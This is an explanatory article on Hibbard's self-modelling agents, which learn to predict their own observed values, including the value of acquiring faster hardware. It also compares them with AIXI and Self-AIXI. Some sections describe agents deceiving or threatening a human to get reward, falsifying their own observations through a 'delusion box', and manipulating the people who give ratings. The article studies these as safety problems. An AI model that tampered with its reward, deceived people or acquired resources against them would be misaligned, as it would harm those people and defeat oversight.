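# Agents that learn a model of their own utility function, and whether this leads them to acquire resources

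## What does it mean for an agent to model its own utility function?

A utility function assigns a number to each course of events, with higher numbers for better ones. The standard formal agent works out what each available action would probably lead to, scores those futures with its utility function, and takes the action with the best score. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposed an agent that instead learns from the record of its past actions. It computes how much utility followed each of them, learns to predict those totals, and takes the action with the highest prediction. Hibbard called it a self-modelling agent because it learns to predict the results of its own evaluations.

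He intended the design for agents with limited computing power that might one day have more. A forward planner has no good way to score the action "get a faster computer", because it would have to calculate now what it could only calculate with the faster computer. An agent that has learned how its results vary with its resources might predict the benefit directly. That ability is also a concern, because one of the dangers he tries to avoid in the same book is agents taking resources from people as a means to some other goal.

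An agent can have a utility function without being able to predict what it will return. For example, a chess program might have a utility function that gives 1 for a won game and 0 for any other. The program can apply this function to a finished game, but it can't tell from the function alone whether a particular opening move tends to lead to a win. To find out, it can search ahead through the possible replies, or it can learn from a store of past games that positions like the present one led to a win about six times in ten. In the second case, the program learns a model of what its own utility function will return.

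### Histories, utilities and values

The formal framework divides time into steps. At step t the agent sends an action aₜ to its environment and receives an observation oₜ, each from a finite set. The interaction history h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ) contains every action and observation so far. Appending a further action a gives ha, and appending the observation o that follows gives hao.

The utility function u assigns each history h a number u(h) between 0 and 1. Hibbard points out that such a function can represent any preferences that rank every pair of histories without cycles. Reinforcement learning is the special case in which the environment sends a numerical reward with each observation, and u(h) is the latest reward.

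To plan, the agent also needs an environment model ρ, which gives the probability ρ(o | ha) of each observation after each action, and a discount γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the weight of a utility for every step of delay. Two equations then define the value of a situation:

v(h) = u(h) + γ maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

The top equation adds the utility of the present moment to the discounted value of the best next action. The bottom equation averages value over the observations that might follow an action, weighted by their probability. Each equation uses the other, so the calculation runs forward through alternating actions and observations until time runs out or the discount makes the rest negligible. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is to take the action with the highest v(ha).

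Suppose a mining machine has two steps left and γ is 0.9. It can dig at a known spot for a utility of 0.4 now and 0.3 if it digs there again. Or it can survey, which brings no utility now but has a 60% chance of revealing a rich seam worth 1 at the next step. If the survey finds nothing, the machine can still dig at the known spot for 0.4.

- Digging first has the value 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.67.
- Surveying first has the value 0.6 × (0 + 0.9 × 1) + 0.4 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.684.

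So the machine surveys. If γ is 0.8, digging is worth 0.64 and surveying is worth 0.608, so the machine digs instead, even though its utility function is the same.

With three actions and two possible observations per step, an agent planning two steps ahead has to consider only 36 histories, but one planning 20 steps ahead has to consider 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Any real agent must approximate, and one way is to learn values from experience.

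### Where the predictions come from

A designer can write the environment model for a chess program by hand, but an agent in an unfamiliar world has to learn one. The usual theoretical approach goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on predicting sequences. It treats every computer program that could have produced the observations, given the agent's actions, as a hypothesis. A program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The probability of a history is the total weight of the programs that reproduce it.

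Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent, uses this model in the two equations above and takes reward as its utility. At every step it considers all programs that fit its history and plans using the futures they jointly predict. Hutter proved that no other agent can earn more reward than AIXI in one environment without earning less in another. This guarantee is modest. AIXI starts with no knowledge of roads, so, as Hibbard remarks, nobody would want to ride in a car it was driving. No computer can run AIXI, because finding the programs that fit would require determining which candidates ever finish running, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can do that.

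AIXI's hypotheses are programs for a Turing machine, an abstract computer with unlimited memory. Hibbard replaces them with finite stochastic programs, which have a fixed amount of memory and can draw random numbers. These programs never call themselves, and they set the length of every loop before it starts. He defends the restriction by citing Seth Lloyd's calculation that the observable universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits.

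He also has the agent use a single program, whereas AIXI averages over many. The agent adopts the program q that maximises P(h | q) × 2^(−ℓ), where P(h | q) is the probability that q generates the recorded history h, and 2^(−ℓ) is the weight for a program ℓ bits long. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 generates the observations 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin generates them with probability 0.125, so the agent adopts the fair-coin program if it is even one bit shorter. After ten observations with eight 1s, the biased program generates the observations with nearly seven times the probability that the fair-coin program does, so the agent adopts the biased program even if it is two bits longer.

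Hibbard proves that a finite search always finds the highest-scoring program. A program that merely lists the recorded observations assigns the history probability 1. If that program is n bits long, its score is 2^(−n). No longer program can score that high, so the agent need only check programs of n bits or fewer. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the history, so the proof shows only that the search is possible in principle. The highest-scoring program need not be the true one, because an improbable run of early observations can give another program a permanently higher score.

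### Utility functions computed from a model

An agent can obtain reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, describes an agent that receives reward whenever a man called Bob presses a button. A capable enough agent could threaten Bob, deceive him, or get somebody else to press it. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, formalize a similar problem with the delusion box, which lets an agent falsify its own observations. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action for the outside world and a small program that transforms the resulting observation before the agent receives it. An agent whose utility is its reward can write a program that turns every reward into 1.

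The agent will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. If p is its probability that the box exists, and r̄ is the average reward it expects without the box, then using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), assuming perfect reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is two-thirds for an agent that expects 0.5, and about 0.91 for one that expects 0.9. Ring and Orseau argue that agents built to reach a goal, or to predict their observations correctly, would also use the box. Of their four agents, only the one that looks for observations it cannot predict would avoid relying on it. They offer most of this as argument, not proof.

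Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, answered with a different kind of utility function. He started from his own case: his dogs were out of sight, he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about the dogs as he believed them to be, whatever was in front of his eyes. A model-based utility function works the same way in two steps. The agent infers an environment model q from its history, then computes utility from the internal states of that model. A history seldom settles which states the model passed through, so the agent averages over the possible sequences of states z:

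u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

In one of Hibbard's two examples, a switch takes a random position every fourth step and holds it in between. The agent observes the switch through a sensor, which it can override with any reading, and earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the switch's next position. While it observes the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the remaining one, an average of 0.875. If it keeps overriding the sensor, it loses track of the switch and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone. If the utility function instead compared the guess with the sensor reading, the agent could make the sensor display its guess and earn 1 every time.

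The idea is that an agent with such a utility function needs accurate estimates of the world's state, and falsified observations make those estimates less accurate. Hibbard demonstrates this in two toy environments but doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. He notes one exception: an agent that has learned the correct model of a fully deterministic world gains nothing from further observation.

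This protection makes the utility function harder to specify. Nobody knows in advance what the learned model will look like, so the designer has to start with a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy", that the agent later matches to something in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or has to keep learning. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) accept that such agents have no motive to tamper with their reward signal, but stress that it is hard to write a utility function by hand, especially when the agent's internal states are as opaque as those of a neural network.

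A utility function computed from a learned model also changes whenever the model improves. The agent cannot predict exactly how it will score next year's events, so it has to learn about its own evaluations.

### Utility, value and human values

In the strict sense, "modelling its utility function" could mean that an agent learns to predict the utility u(h) of a given history h. The mining machine would learn that a survey brings 0 utility at the moment it happens. An agent might need such a model if it had no direct access to its utility function, or if that function kept changing.

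Learning the value function is a different task from learning the utility function. The survey has a utility of 0 but a value of 0.684, because its value also depends on how the world responds, how steeply the agent discounts future utility, and what the agent does next. An agent can therefore know its utility function completely and still have to learn its value function. Hibbard gives the example of a DeepMind system that learned to play seven Atari games from the screen and the score. It learned v(ha) directly, without a separate environment model or forward recursion, and did better than the best human players on three of the games.

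Hibbard's self-modelling agent learns mainly from observed values, the discounted sums of the utilities that followed its past actions. If a survey led to a rich seam, the observed value is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If it led back to the known spot, the value is 0.36. A learner that meets these results in a ratio of six to four will predict 0.684 for the next survey. This is the same figure that forward planning gave, but the learner reaches it without representing seams or digging. The agent is therefore "self-modelling" in a narrow sense. It models the values its evaluations produce, and through them the procedure that computes those values, but it need not model its own code or hardware.

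A third task is learning what humans value, where the unknown is someone else's utility function. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that spreads its belief over many candidate utility functions and treats rewards as evidence about which one is true. In their example, a chess player does not know at first which positions count as wins and infers this from its rewards. In Hibbard's proposal, one system observes people and builds a model of them. A second system asks the modelled people to rate possible futures between 0 and 1 and uses the average rating as its utility function. In his complete design, human ratings supply the utilities, and the self-modelling agent learns to predict the values that result from them.

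The literature uses "value learning" for two different tasks. Hibbard compares his agent to "value-learning AI designs", by which he means systems such as the Atari player that predict their own returns. Everitt and Hutter, who credit the idea to Daniel Dewey, use the term for agents that try to discover the true utility function. An agent can predict its returns well without discovering what people want. For example, a reward-seeking agent that predicted its returns perfectly would predict that the delusion box gives a reward of 1 at every step.

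## How does Hibbard's self-modelling agent choose its actions?

An agent with a faster computer could approximate the two planning equations better and so obtain more utility. In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, his 2014 paper for the AGI-14 conference, Hibbard pointed out that an agent that plans forward can't calculate how much more utility it would gain.

Suppose an agent has three actions and two possible observations per step, and its computer can examine about 1,300 histories before the agent has to act. Each step multiplies the number of histories by six, so the agent can plan four steps ahead (6⁴ = 1,296). A computer six times as fast would let it plan five steps ahead. To find out how much the faster computer would help, the agent would have to work out which actions it would choose with five-step plans, and each choice would require examining 7,776 histories.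 It would have to simulate a long series of these choices, and it can't finish even one in time. As Hibbard puts it, the environment will not wait while the agent slowly simulates what it would compute with greater resources.

The planning equations also leave out the benefits of the upgrade. The term maxₐ v(ha) means that the agent takes the best available action at every future step. Calculating faster wouldn't improve those choices, so the exact equations give extra computing power no value of its own. The equations use one environment model throughout, so they don't allow for a future in which the agent predicts more accurately. They also use fixed sets of actions and observations, so the agent can't gain a new arm or camera. Hibbard makes these last two points in the book, and adds that the equations can't represent damage to the agent or the benefit of self-protection.

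Forward planning can go wrong in the same way whenever an action changes how the agent itself will behave. A post on a research forum, *World-models containing self-models*, gives the example of an action that brings a moderately large reward but forces the agent to do nothing for the rest of the episode. The agent's model gives the next state for each state and action. It correctly describes what happens when the agent does nothing, but omits that the agent will have no choice. Suppose an episode lasts five steps, the tempting action brings 0.9, an ordinary action brings 0.3, and doing nothing brings 0. The planner expects 0.9 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.1 if it starts with the tempting action and 1.5 from five ordinary ones, so it takes the tempting action and gets 0.9. It will make the same mistake in the next episode, even though its record shows a total of 0.9 every time.

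In 2012 Hibbard suggested that the environment model should include the agent's own implementation, so that the agent could work out the consequences of modifying it. The self-modelling agent doesn't need such a detailed description of itself, because its record includes the results of actions that changed the agent.

### Observed values

After step t, the agent goes back through its history. For every step i it adds up the discounted utilities that followed its action at that step:

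ovₜ(i) = discrete( Σⱼ γ^(j−i) u(hⱼ) / (1 − γ^(t−i+1)) ), with j running from i to t

Here ovₜ(i) is the observed value of step i, calculated at step t. The history up to step j is hⱼ, and u(hⱼ) is its utility. The factor γ^(j−i) shrinks that utility more the longer after the action it came. The exponent t − i + 1 is the number of utilities in the sum. The function discrete rounds the result to the nearest member of a finite set R, such as the numbers that a computer can store, so that a program can assign a probability to each possible value.

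For example, suppose γ is 0.5 and the agent has received utilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 in its first three steps.

- For step 1, the sum is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.6. The divisor is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, so the observed value is about 0.69.
- For step 2, the sum is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. The divisor is 0.75, so the observed value is about 1.07.
- For step 3, the sum is 0.8 and the divisor is 0.5, so the observed value is 1.6.

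The divisor corrects for the record stopping at the present. If an agent with this discount received 0.4 at every step forever, the total following each action would be 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + …, or 0.8. But the record gives a total of only 0.7 for the third-latest step and 0.4 for the latest. Without the divisor, every record would show values falling towards the end even when nothing in the world had changed. Dividing 0.7 by 0.875 and 0.4 by 0.5 gives 0.8 both times.

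When utilities vary, this scaling amounts to guessing that the recorded utilities will repeat forever in the same order. The 1.6 for step 3 is the total for a utility of 0.8 at every step, and the 1.07 for step 2 is the total for the sequence 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. The mining machine's observed values of 0.9 and 0.36 needed no scaling because its problem ended after two steps, so the sums were already complete.

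### From the record to an action

The agent next pairs each observation in its history with the observed value from the same step. The pair o′ᵢ = (oᵢ, ovₜ(i)) replaces oᵢ, and the extended history is h′ₜ = (a₁, o′₁, …, aₜ, o′ₜ). The agent then treats its own values like its other observations.

It then looks for the program that best explains the extended history, with the same balance of probability against length as before:

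q = the program that maximises P(h′ₜ | q) × 2^(−ℓ)

As before, ℓ is the length of q in bits, but q now has to account for the observed values as well as the observations. To score well, a program has to contain a procedure that produces roughly the right values. The procedure might be a rule of thumb or resemble the agent's own calculation.

Finally, the agent uses q to predict the observed value of each action a that it could take next. The program gives a probability to every pair (o, r) of a next observation and a next observed value. The agent adds these up over the observations to get the probability of each r, and then averages:

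ρ(r | h′ₜa) = Σₒ ρ(h′ₜa(o, r)) / Σₒ Σᵣ′ ρ(h′ₜa(o, r′))

v(hₜa) = Σᵣ r × ρ(r | h′ₜa)

In the top equation, ρ(h′ₜa(o, r)) is the probability that q generates the extended history and then, after action a, the pair (o, r). The denominator sums this probability over every possible pair, where r′ stands for each possible value, so that the resulting probabilities add up to 1. The agent takes the action with the highest v(hₜa).

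Suppose the next observation will be either light or dark. For one action, q gives a probability of 0.4 to light with a value of 1.6, 0.2 to light with a value of 0.8, 0.1 to dark with a value of 1.6, and 0.3 to dark with a value of 0.8. The values 1.6 and 0.8 each have a total probability of 0.5, so the predicted value of the action is 1.2. If q predicts a value of 1 for every other action, the agent takes this one.

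The agent doesn't plan beyond the next action. The observed values already include the results of whatever it did afterwards on earlier occasions, with the hardware it had at the time. Hibbard (2015) therefore writes in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* that the design makes no assumption about the agent's future form.

### Predicting an upgrade without simulating it

*Self modeling and motivated value selection* (Hibbard, 2015) quotes an email in which Benja Fallenstein, a fellow researcher, gives a simple account of the idea. Suppose an agent's average score rises significantly every time it upgrades its hardware. A model far too small to simulate the world or the agent could still learn this relationship and predict a higher score after the next upgrade.

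Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent has been getting a utility of 0.2 per step, so its ordinary actions have an observed value of 2. It spends one step on an upgrade, which brings no utility, and from then on gets 0.4 per step. The observed value of the upgrade eventually settles at 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. A long time later, a second upgrade raises the utility to 0.6 per step, and its observed value settles at 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. A short program could capture both results without describing a computer or its speed, using the rule that an upgrade takes one step, which brings no utility, and then adds 2 to the value of ordinary actions. It would predict a value of 0.9 × (6 + 2) = 7.2 for a third upgrade and 6 for carrying on as before.

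It might also be wrong. Utilities can't exceed 1, so with this discount no value can exceed 10, but the same rule would predict 10.8 for an upgrade by an agent that already gets 1 at every step. To do better, the program would have to learn how the benefit shrinks. Hibbard's own example of such a relationship comes from measurements by Ferreira, who found that a chess program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, depends in an approximately regular way on how far ahead it searches. Someone can use this relationship to estimate how well an improved program would play before building it.

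The replies to *World-models containing self-models* explain why an agent might have to rely on such shortcuts, and what it gives up by doing so. An agent that runs every hypothesis of up to l bits for up to time t takes about 2ˡ × t in total. Even if l is only 20, that is about a million times as long as any one hypothesis can run, so no hypothesis has time to simulate the agent step by step. A hypothesis can still predict a quantity such as the agent's score directly. But one reply objects that if some property of the agent's code affects the score, the agent can't tell until it runs that part of the code.

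The same objection applies to Hibbard's design. An agent that has doubled its memory several times can predict the result of doubling it again, but its past upgrades are a poor guide to what will happen when it first uses an unfamiliar kind of hardware. Hibbard's book offers a partial answer, which is that the designers would force various upgrades on the agent during a training stage, so that it had a record of their results before it was free to choose its own.

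### The newest entries are the least reliable

The agent has to revise an observed value as more utilities arrive. If the agent with utilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 takes a fourth step and gets only 0.1, its record changes as follows:

| Step | Utility | Observed value after step 3 | Observed value after step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.13 |
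| 4 | 0.1 | – | 0.20 |

The value for step 1 hardly changes, while the value for step 3 falls by almost a third because it had depended on a single utility. In general, an observed value that includes n utilities is still missing a fraction γⁿ of the total weight. This fraction drops below 1% after 7 steps when γ is 0.5, and after 459 steps when γ is 0.99.

The latest observed value is always a single utility divided by 1 − γ. If γ is 0.9, that multiplies the utility by ten. An action that brings a utility of 1 and then nothing has a true total of 1, but it is first recorded as 10, the highest value possible. The upgrade that eventually reached 3.6 is first recorded as 0, then rises to 1.89 after one step, 2.52 after two and 3.42 after ten. So the latest values in the record are too high for actions that bring utility at once and too low for actions that bring it later.

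This affects the prediction for the next action, because the formula can't calculate that value. No utilities exist yet for step t + 1, so the sum and the divisor are both 0. The prediction therefore depends entirely on how the program q continues the sequence. In the example, a program that continued the rise from 0.69 to 1.07 to 1.6 would predict a value close to the maximum of 2 for the fourth step, because of one good utility at the third.

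A longer record reduces this problem but might not remove it. With γ at 0.9 and a record of 1,000 steps, only the last 43 observed values are missing more than 1% of their weight. A program that fits the first 957 values and ignores the irregularity at the end will predict something like a settled value, which is what the agent needs. But a longer program could switch after step 957 to a rule that gives more and more weight to the immediate utility. It might fit the last 43 values so much better that it gets the higher score despite its length. It would then apply the same rule to step 1,001, and the agent would choose the action with the highest utility at the very next step, which Hibbard's definitions do not rule out.

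The agent rewrites the recent entries at every step and then searches for a program again, so the sequence it learns from keeps changing. The usual guarantees for sequence prediction don't apply here without further argument, because they assume that past entries stay the same.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, dealt with the same difficulty differently. Their agent, AIQI, also predicts the discounted total of rewards that follows each action, which they call the return, and usually takes the action with the highest predicted return. To compute the return of the latest action, it would need rewards that it has not yet received. Kim and Lee therefore count only the rewards from H steps, beginning with the action's own step, and insert returns into the history only at every Nth step, where N is at least H.

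If H is 3 and N is 4, the agent at step 13 uses its returns from steps 9, 5 and 1. The return from step 9 depends on the rewards at steps 9, 10 and 11, which the agent already has. At step 14 it switches to another predictor, which uses the returns from steps 10, 6 and 2. The agent cycles through four predictors in this way, and each learns from returns that will never change.

The drawback is that AIQI has to wait before it can use an action's return. If γ is 0.99 and the designers want to leave out no more than 1% of the weight, H has to be 459, so the wait is at least 459 steps. Hibbard's agent has an estimate immediately, although it is poor at first.

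### Three versions of the agent

In the AGI-14 paper, a single program predicts both the next observation and the next observed value. Hibbard describes this program as a unified model of the agent and its environment. He allows the utility function to depend on a learned model, and avoids a circular definition by taking that model from an earlier time step. His notation for an observed value, ov(hᵢ₋₁aᵢ), includes only the action and the history before it, so it doesn't show that the value changes later.

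Hibbard's 2015 paper, written for an AAAI workshop, keeps the single program. It introduces the notation ovₜ(i), where the subscript shows when the agent made the calculation, and spells out the sum over observations. Hibbard also argues for using one program. Because shorter programs score higher, the best program will tend to use the same explanation for the agent's own improvements and for those it sees in other agents. The agent could then learn what an upgrade does by watching another agent get one. The second half of the paper replaces the general utility function with one based on human ratings, and sets some observed values to 0 to discourage the agent from manipulating the people who give the ratings.

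In the book, Hibbard separates the model of values from the model of the environment because he has added the option of choosing an action at random, which can help against an opponent who predicts the agent's moves. Suppose the agent chooses randomly between left and right, and goes left. The environment responds to "left" in the same way whether or not the choice was random, so the history used to learn the environment model should record only that the agent went left. But when the agent evaluates the option of choosing randomly, it doesn't yet know which way it will go. The model of values should therefore be learned from a history that records the random choice and leaves out its result. Because the two models need different records of the same step, one program can't learn both from a single history.

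The simplest version in the book predicts values from the agent's choices alone. This is possible in theory, but Hibbard compares it to learning a video game from the score without seeing the screen. He therefore gives the value model the observations too, as additional inputs that it doesn't have to predict. This creates a gap, because the agent has to evaluate its next action before it knows what it will observe. The environment model fills it:

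v(hₜa) = Σₒ ρ′(o | hₜa) × Σᵣ r × ρ″(r | h″ₜ(a, o))

Here ρ′ is the environment model's probability for each next observation o, and ρ″ is the value model's probability for each observed value r after the agent has taken action a and seen o. The history h″ₜ lists each action and its resulting observation as one input, followed by the observed value. Suppose the environment model gives a survey a 60% chance of finding a rich seam. If the value model predicts an average of 7 after a successful survey and 4 after an unsuccessful one, the survey has a predicted value of 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.8.

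The separation makes it harder to learn from other agents. The value model still receives observations of them, but explaining how another agent improved raises its score only if that also helps predict this agent's values. The benefit is that the value model is scored only on predicting values. If each observation were a camera image with thousands of pixels, a single combined model would have to account for every pixel as well as one number for the value. An approximate search might then settle on a program that predicts images well but values poorly.

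The book also allows the sets of actions and observations to grow. At each step, a fixed rule matches every old action and observation to its counterpart in the larger set. An agent that acquires a second camera can therefore still use the history it recorded with only the first.

### What a computer could calculate

Hibbard describes the agent as "finitely computable (although expensive and must be approximated)". The proof that a finite search finds the best program still applies to the extended history. Everything else the agent calculates is a sum or a comparison over a finite set.

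With a fixed utility function, the observed values take little computation. The agent can start at the latest step and work backwards, multiplying the running sum by γ and adding one utility at a time, so 1,000 steps take about 1,000 additions. The book's utility function needs more computation because it changes with time. To calculate the value of step i, the agent applies the environment model and human values from just before that step to every history from step i onwards. It can't reuse the results for step i + 1 because they were calculated with a different model. For 1,000 such steps, it needs 1,000 environment models and 500,500 evaluations of utility, and in each evaluation it has to simulate people rating a possible world.

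The exponential search for the best program is harder still, and self-modelling does not shorten it. The agent no longer has to work through all possible futures, but it still has to find a program that explains the past. In the book's version, it has to do this for values as well as for the environment. In practice, it would have to settle for a good program instead of the best one. Hibbard mentions deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as one way to find such a program.

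He also suggests that the designers shorten useful programs by adding ready-made functions to the programming language. Only the bits that call a function then count towards a program's length. If a physics routine takes 500 bits to write out but 12 bits to call, a program that calls it gets 2⁴⁸⁸ times the weight of one that writes it out. For the environment model, Hibbard proposes functions for known physical, biological and economic processes. For the value model, he proposes parts of the procedure that computes utility, and even parts of the old forward recursion. But the search does not have to use them, because a value model that had to use the forward recursion would again be unable to evaluate an upgrade.

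## Does choosing by predicted values lead to good decisions?

An agent can predict its observed values perfectly and still choose badly, because each observed value depends on what the agent did afterwards.

Suppose an agent plays the same two-step game many times. Going left yields 0.5. Going right leads to a second choice, between a good action that yields 1 and a bad action that yields 0. Early on, the agent went right ten times and took the bad action nine times. Without discounting, its observed values average 0.1 for "right" and 0.5 for "left", so it goes left. The best plan is to go right and then take the good action. If something made the agent go right, it would take the good action, because it already predicts 1 for that action and 0 for the bad one. But its prediction for "right" still reflects the nine mistakes, and as long as it goes left, it gets no new data to correct that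 prediction.

A forward planner with the same experience would go right at once, because it assumes that it will take the best action at the second step, whatever it did in the past. That assumption is correct here, though it can mislead a planner in other cases.

An agent could misjudge upgrades in the same way. If it has bought faster hardware ten times and left it idle nine times, it will predict little benefit from the next purchase, even if it has since learned to use the hardware.

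### One step of improvement

If the predictions are accurate, the predicted value of an action is the value of taking that action once and then behaving as before. The value of the old behaviour is the average of these values over the actions the agent used to take, and the highest value can't be lower than the average. So an agent that takes the action with the highest predicted value does at least as well as before, and doing the same at every later step can't make the result worse. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this policy improvement.

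Repeated improvement can lead to the best plan. In the example, one round changes the second choice from bad to good and leaves the first choice at "left". With the new second choice, "right" is worth 1, so another round changes the first choice to "right". But the agent must first re-evaluate "right" after its behaviour there has changed, and an agent that learns only from its record has to go right again to do so.

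It might have to do so several times. If it predicts by simple averages and takes the good action on every new visit, "right" overtakes "left" on the ninth, when the average reaches 10/19, or about 0.53. A better model could detect sooner that the agent no longer takes the bad action. It could even include the rule that the agent takes whichever action has the highest predicted value, and so predict 1 without any new visit. Hibbard's design allows for such a model, but nothing guarantees that the agent will find it.

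### Self-AIXI

Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero search ahead and then train a neural network to predict the moves the search selected. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to an idealized agent, Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own actions and uses the predictions instead of searching for the best future plan.

The agent doesn't know in advance which policy it will turn out to follow, so it spreads its belief over a class of possible policies π:

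ζ(a | h) = Σ_π ω(π | h) π(a | h)

Here π(a | h) is the probability that policy π takes action a after history h, and ω(π | h) is the agent's current weight for π. After each action, the agent raises the weights of the policies that made the action likely and lowers the others. The mixture ζ therefore gives the agent's prediction of its own next action. Self-AIXI also has a mixture of environments, ξ, like AIXI's. With the latest reward as u(h), it calculates values as follows:

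v(h) = u(h) + γ Σₐ ζ(a | h) v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ξ(o | ha) v(hao)

These are the planning equations with one change. A planner takes the maximum over its future actions, while Self-AIXI averages over the actions it predicts it will take. It then chooses the present action with the highest v(ha), which is one step of policy improvement on its predicted behaviour.

If ζ gives the bad action a probability of 0.9, Self-AIXI also values "right" at 0.1. But it stores its beliefs about the game separately from its beliefs about itself, so if it learned in another game that it no longer makes such mistakes, it could recalculate the value of "right" without going there.

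The agent's choice can also be evidence about its policy. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.1 to the hypothesis that it always goes right and then takes the good action, and 0.9 to the hypothesis that it goes right one time in ten and then takes the bad action. With these weights, "right" is worth 0.1. But going right is ten times as likely under the first hypothesis. If the agent takes that into account, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 0.53, and "right" becomes the better choice. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that one equation in the original paper omits this update, probably by mistake. Their own definition includes it, as do the equations above.

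### The claim that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI

Catt and colleagues argue that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, whose policy achieves the highest possible value under ξ. They claim that, in every environment with positive weight in ξ, the expected gap between the two policies' values under ξ shrinks to zero.

The argument starts with the agent's predictions of its own actions. If Self-AIXI's true policy is in the class of policies it considers and has a positive weight, the mixture ζ comes to predict its actions correctly. Game theorists call this kind of condition a grain of truth. Learning can fail without it. For example, a learner that considers only coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time will never learn that a coin is fair.

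The remedy for coins is to consider more hypotheses, but this is harder for Self-AIXI because its policy depends on ζ, which is a mixture of the policies in its class. Adding policies to the class can therefore change Self-AIXI's own policy, which the class has to contain. Kalai and Lehrer raised the same problem for games in 1993. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who assumes that her opponent chooses each move with a fixed frequency will answer a long run of rock with paper. Her moves then depend on his earlier moves, so if he reasons the same way, her assumption about him is false.

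Catt and colleagues assumed that a suitable class exists and left finding one to later work. Wyeth and colleagues then constructed one using reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that let programs predict their own behaviour.

Once ζ predicts the agent correctly, the agent behaves almost as predicted. Since it always takes the action with the highest value, changing one action would gain it almost nothing. Catt and colleagues then need to show that an agent that can't gain by changing one action also can't gain by changing its whole plan. The left-or-right agent is a counterexample. If it expects to go on making mistakes after "right", it gains nothing by changing either choice alone, though it would gain by changing both.

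To exclude such cases, they assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy". In each situation, the shortfall is the best possible value minus the value of the agent's predicted behaviour. The agent is sensible off-policy if the expected shortfall after any next action is less than about 1/γ times the expected shortfall after the agent's own next action. The factor 1/γ is 1.11 when γ is 0.9 and 1.01 when γ is 0.99.

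The left-or-right agent exceeds it. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent always goes left, which costs it 0.5 in every round. After it goes left, its remaining shortfall comes only from later rounds and is 0.5 × (0.81 + 0.81² + …), or about 2.13. If it had gone right, it would also expect to lose 0.9 in the present round, for a total of 3.03, which is 1.42 times as much. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies the condition except in some unusual classes of environment, but they don't prove it.

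They also ran a small experiment with two computable agents. Both searched ahead by simulating 500 possible futures at each step. One chose the simulated future actions at random, and the other chose them with a learned model of its own behaviour. In single runs of 10,000 steps, the self-model raised the final average reward from −1.0 to 1.08 in a maze, from −0.29 to 0.5 in a game called Tiger, and from 0 to 0.24 on a small grid. It made little difference in poker and rock-paper-scissors. These results suggest that a self-model can guide a search, but the experiment didn't include an agent that acts without searching. Both agents also took random actions, about one step in five at the start, which the theoretical Self-AIXI never does.

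### The gap in the proof

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that the off-policy condition is "inscrutable and essentially assumes the conclusion". His example is an agent that wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim, but an agent that isn't sure it would swim might stay on the shore and never find out. The condition rules this out by requiring, in effect, that the agent already knows it would swim.

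AIXI can also fail to explore if it believes the water might be deadly. Self-AIXI can fail even when it knows everything about the water, because it doubts its own later choices.

Such doubt is sometimes useful. Wyeth also describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions could learn that it misbehaves there and stay out. It can do this because, unlike AIXI, it doesn't assume that it will carry out its plans, which is also why the swimmer stays on the shore.

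Wyeth tried to replace the condition with a clearer one. He argued that in a deterministic environment, a similar agent would be nearly optimal if it was almost certain of both the environment and its own way of choosing. He later marked this theorem as broken because the agent might still underestimate the values of actions it doesn't take. He thinks the theorem is probably false as stated.

Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown the off-policy condition to hold for any combination of policies and environments. The proof of convergence for the original agent is therefore incomplete.

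### Why random exploration helps

Kim and Lee changed Self-AIXI so that, with a small probability τ, it chooses among all actions at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest value as before. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, a 2025 paper, interprets Self-AIXI in terms of empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. The paper, too, notes that the agent has to explore enough to gather the right data.

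If τ is 0.02, the left-or-right agent goes right by chance in about one of every 100 rounds. It almost always takes the good action after going right, so even an agent that predicts by simple averages would make the nine visits it needs in roughly 900 rounds.

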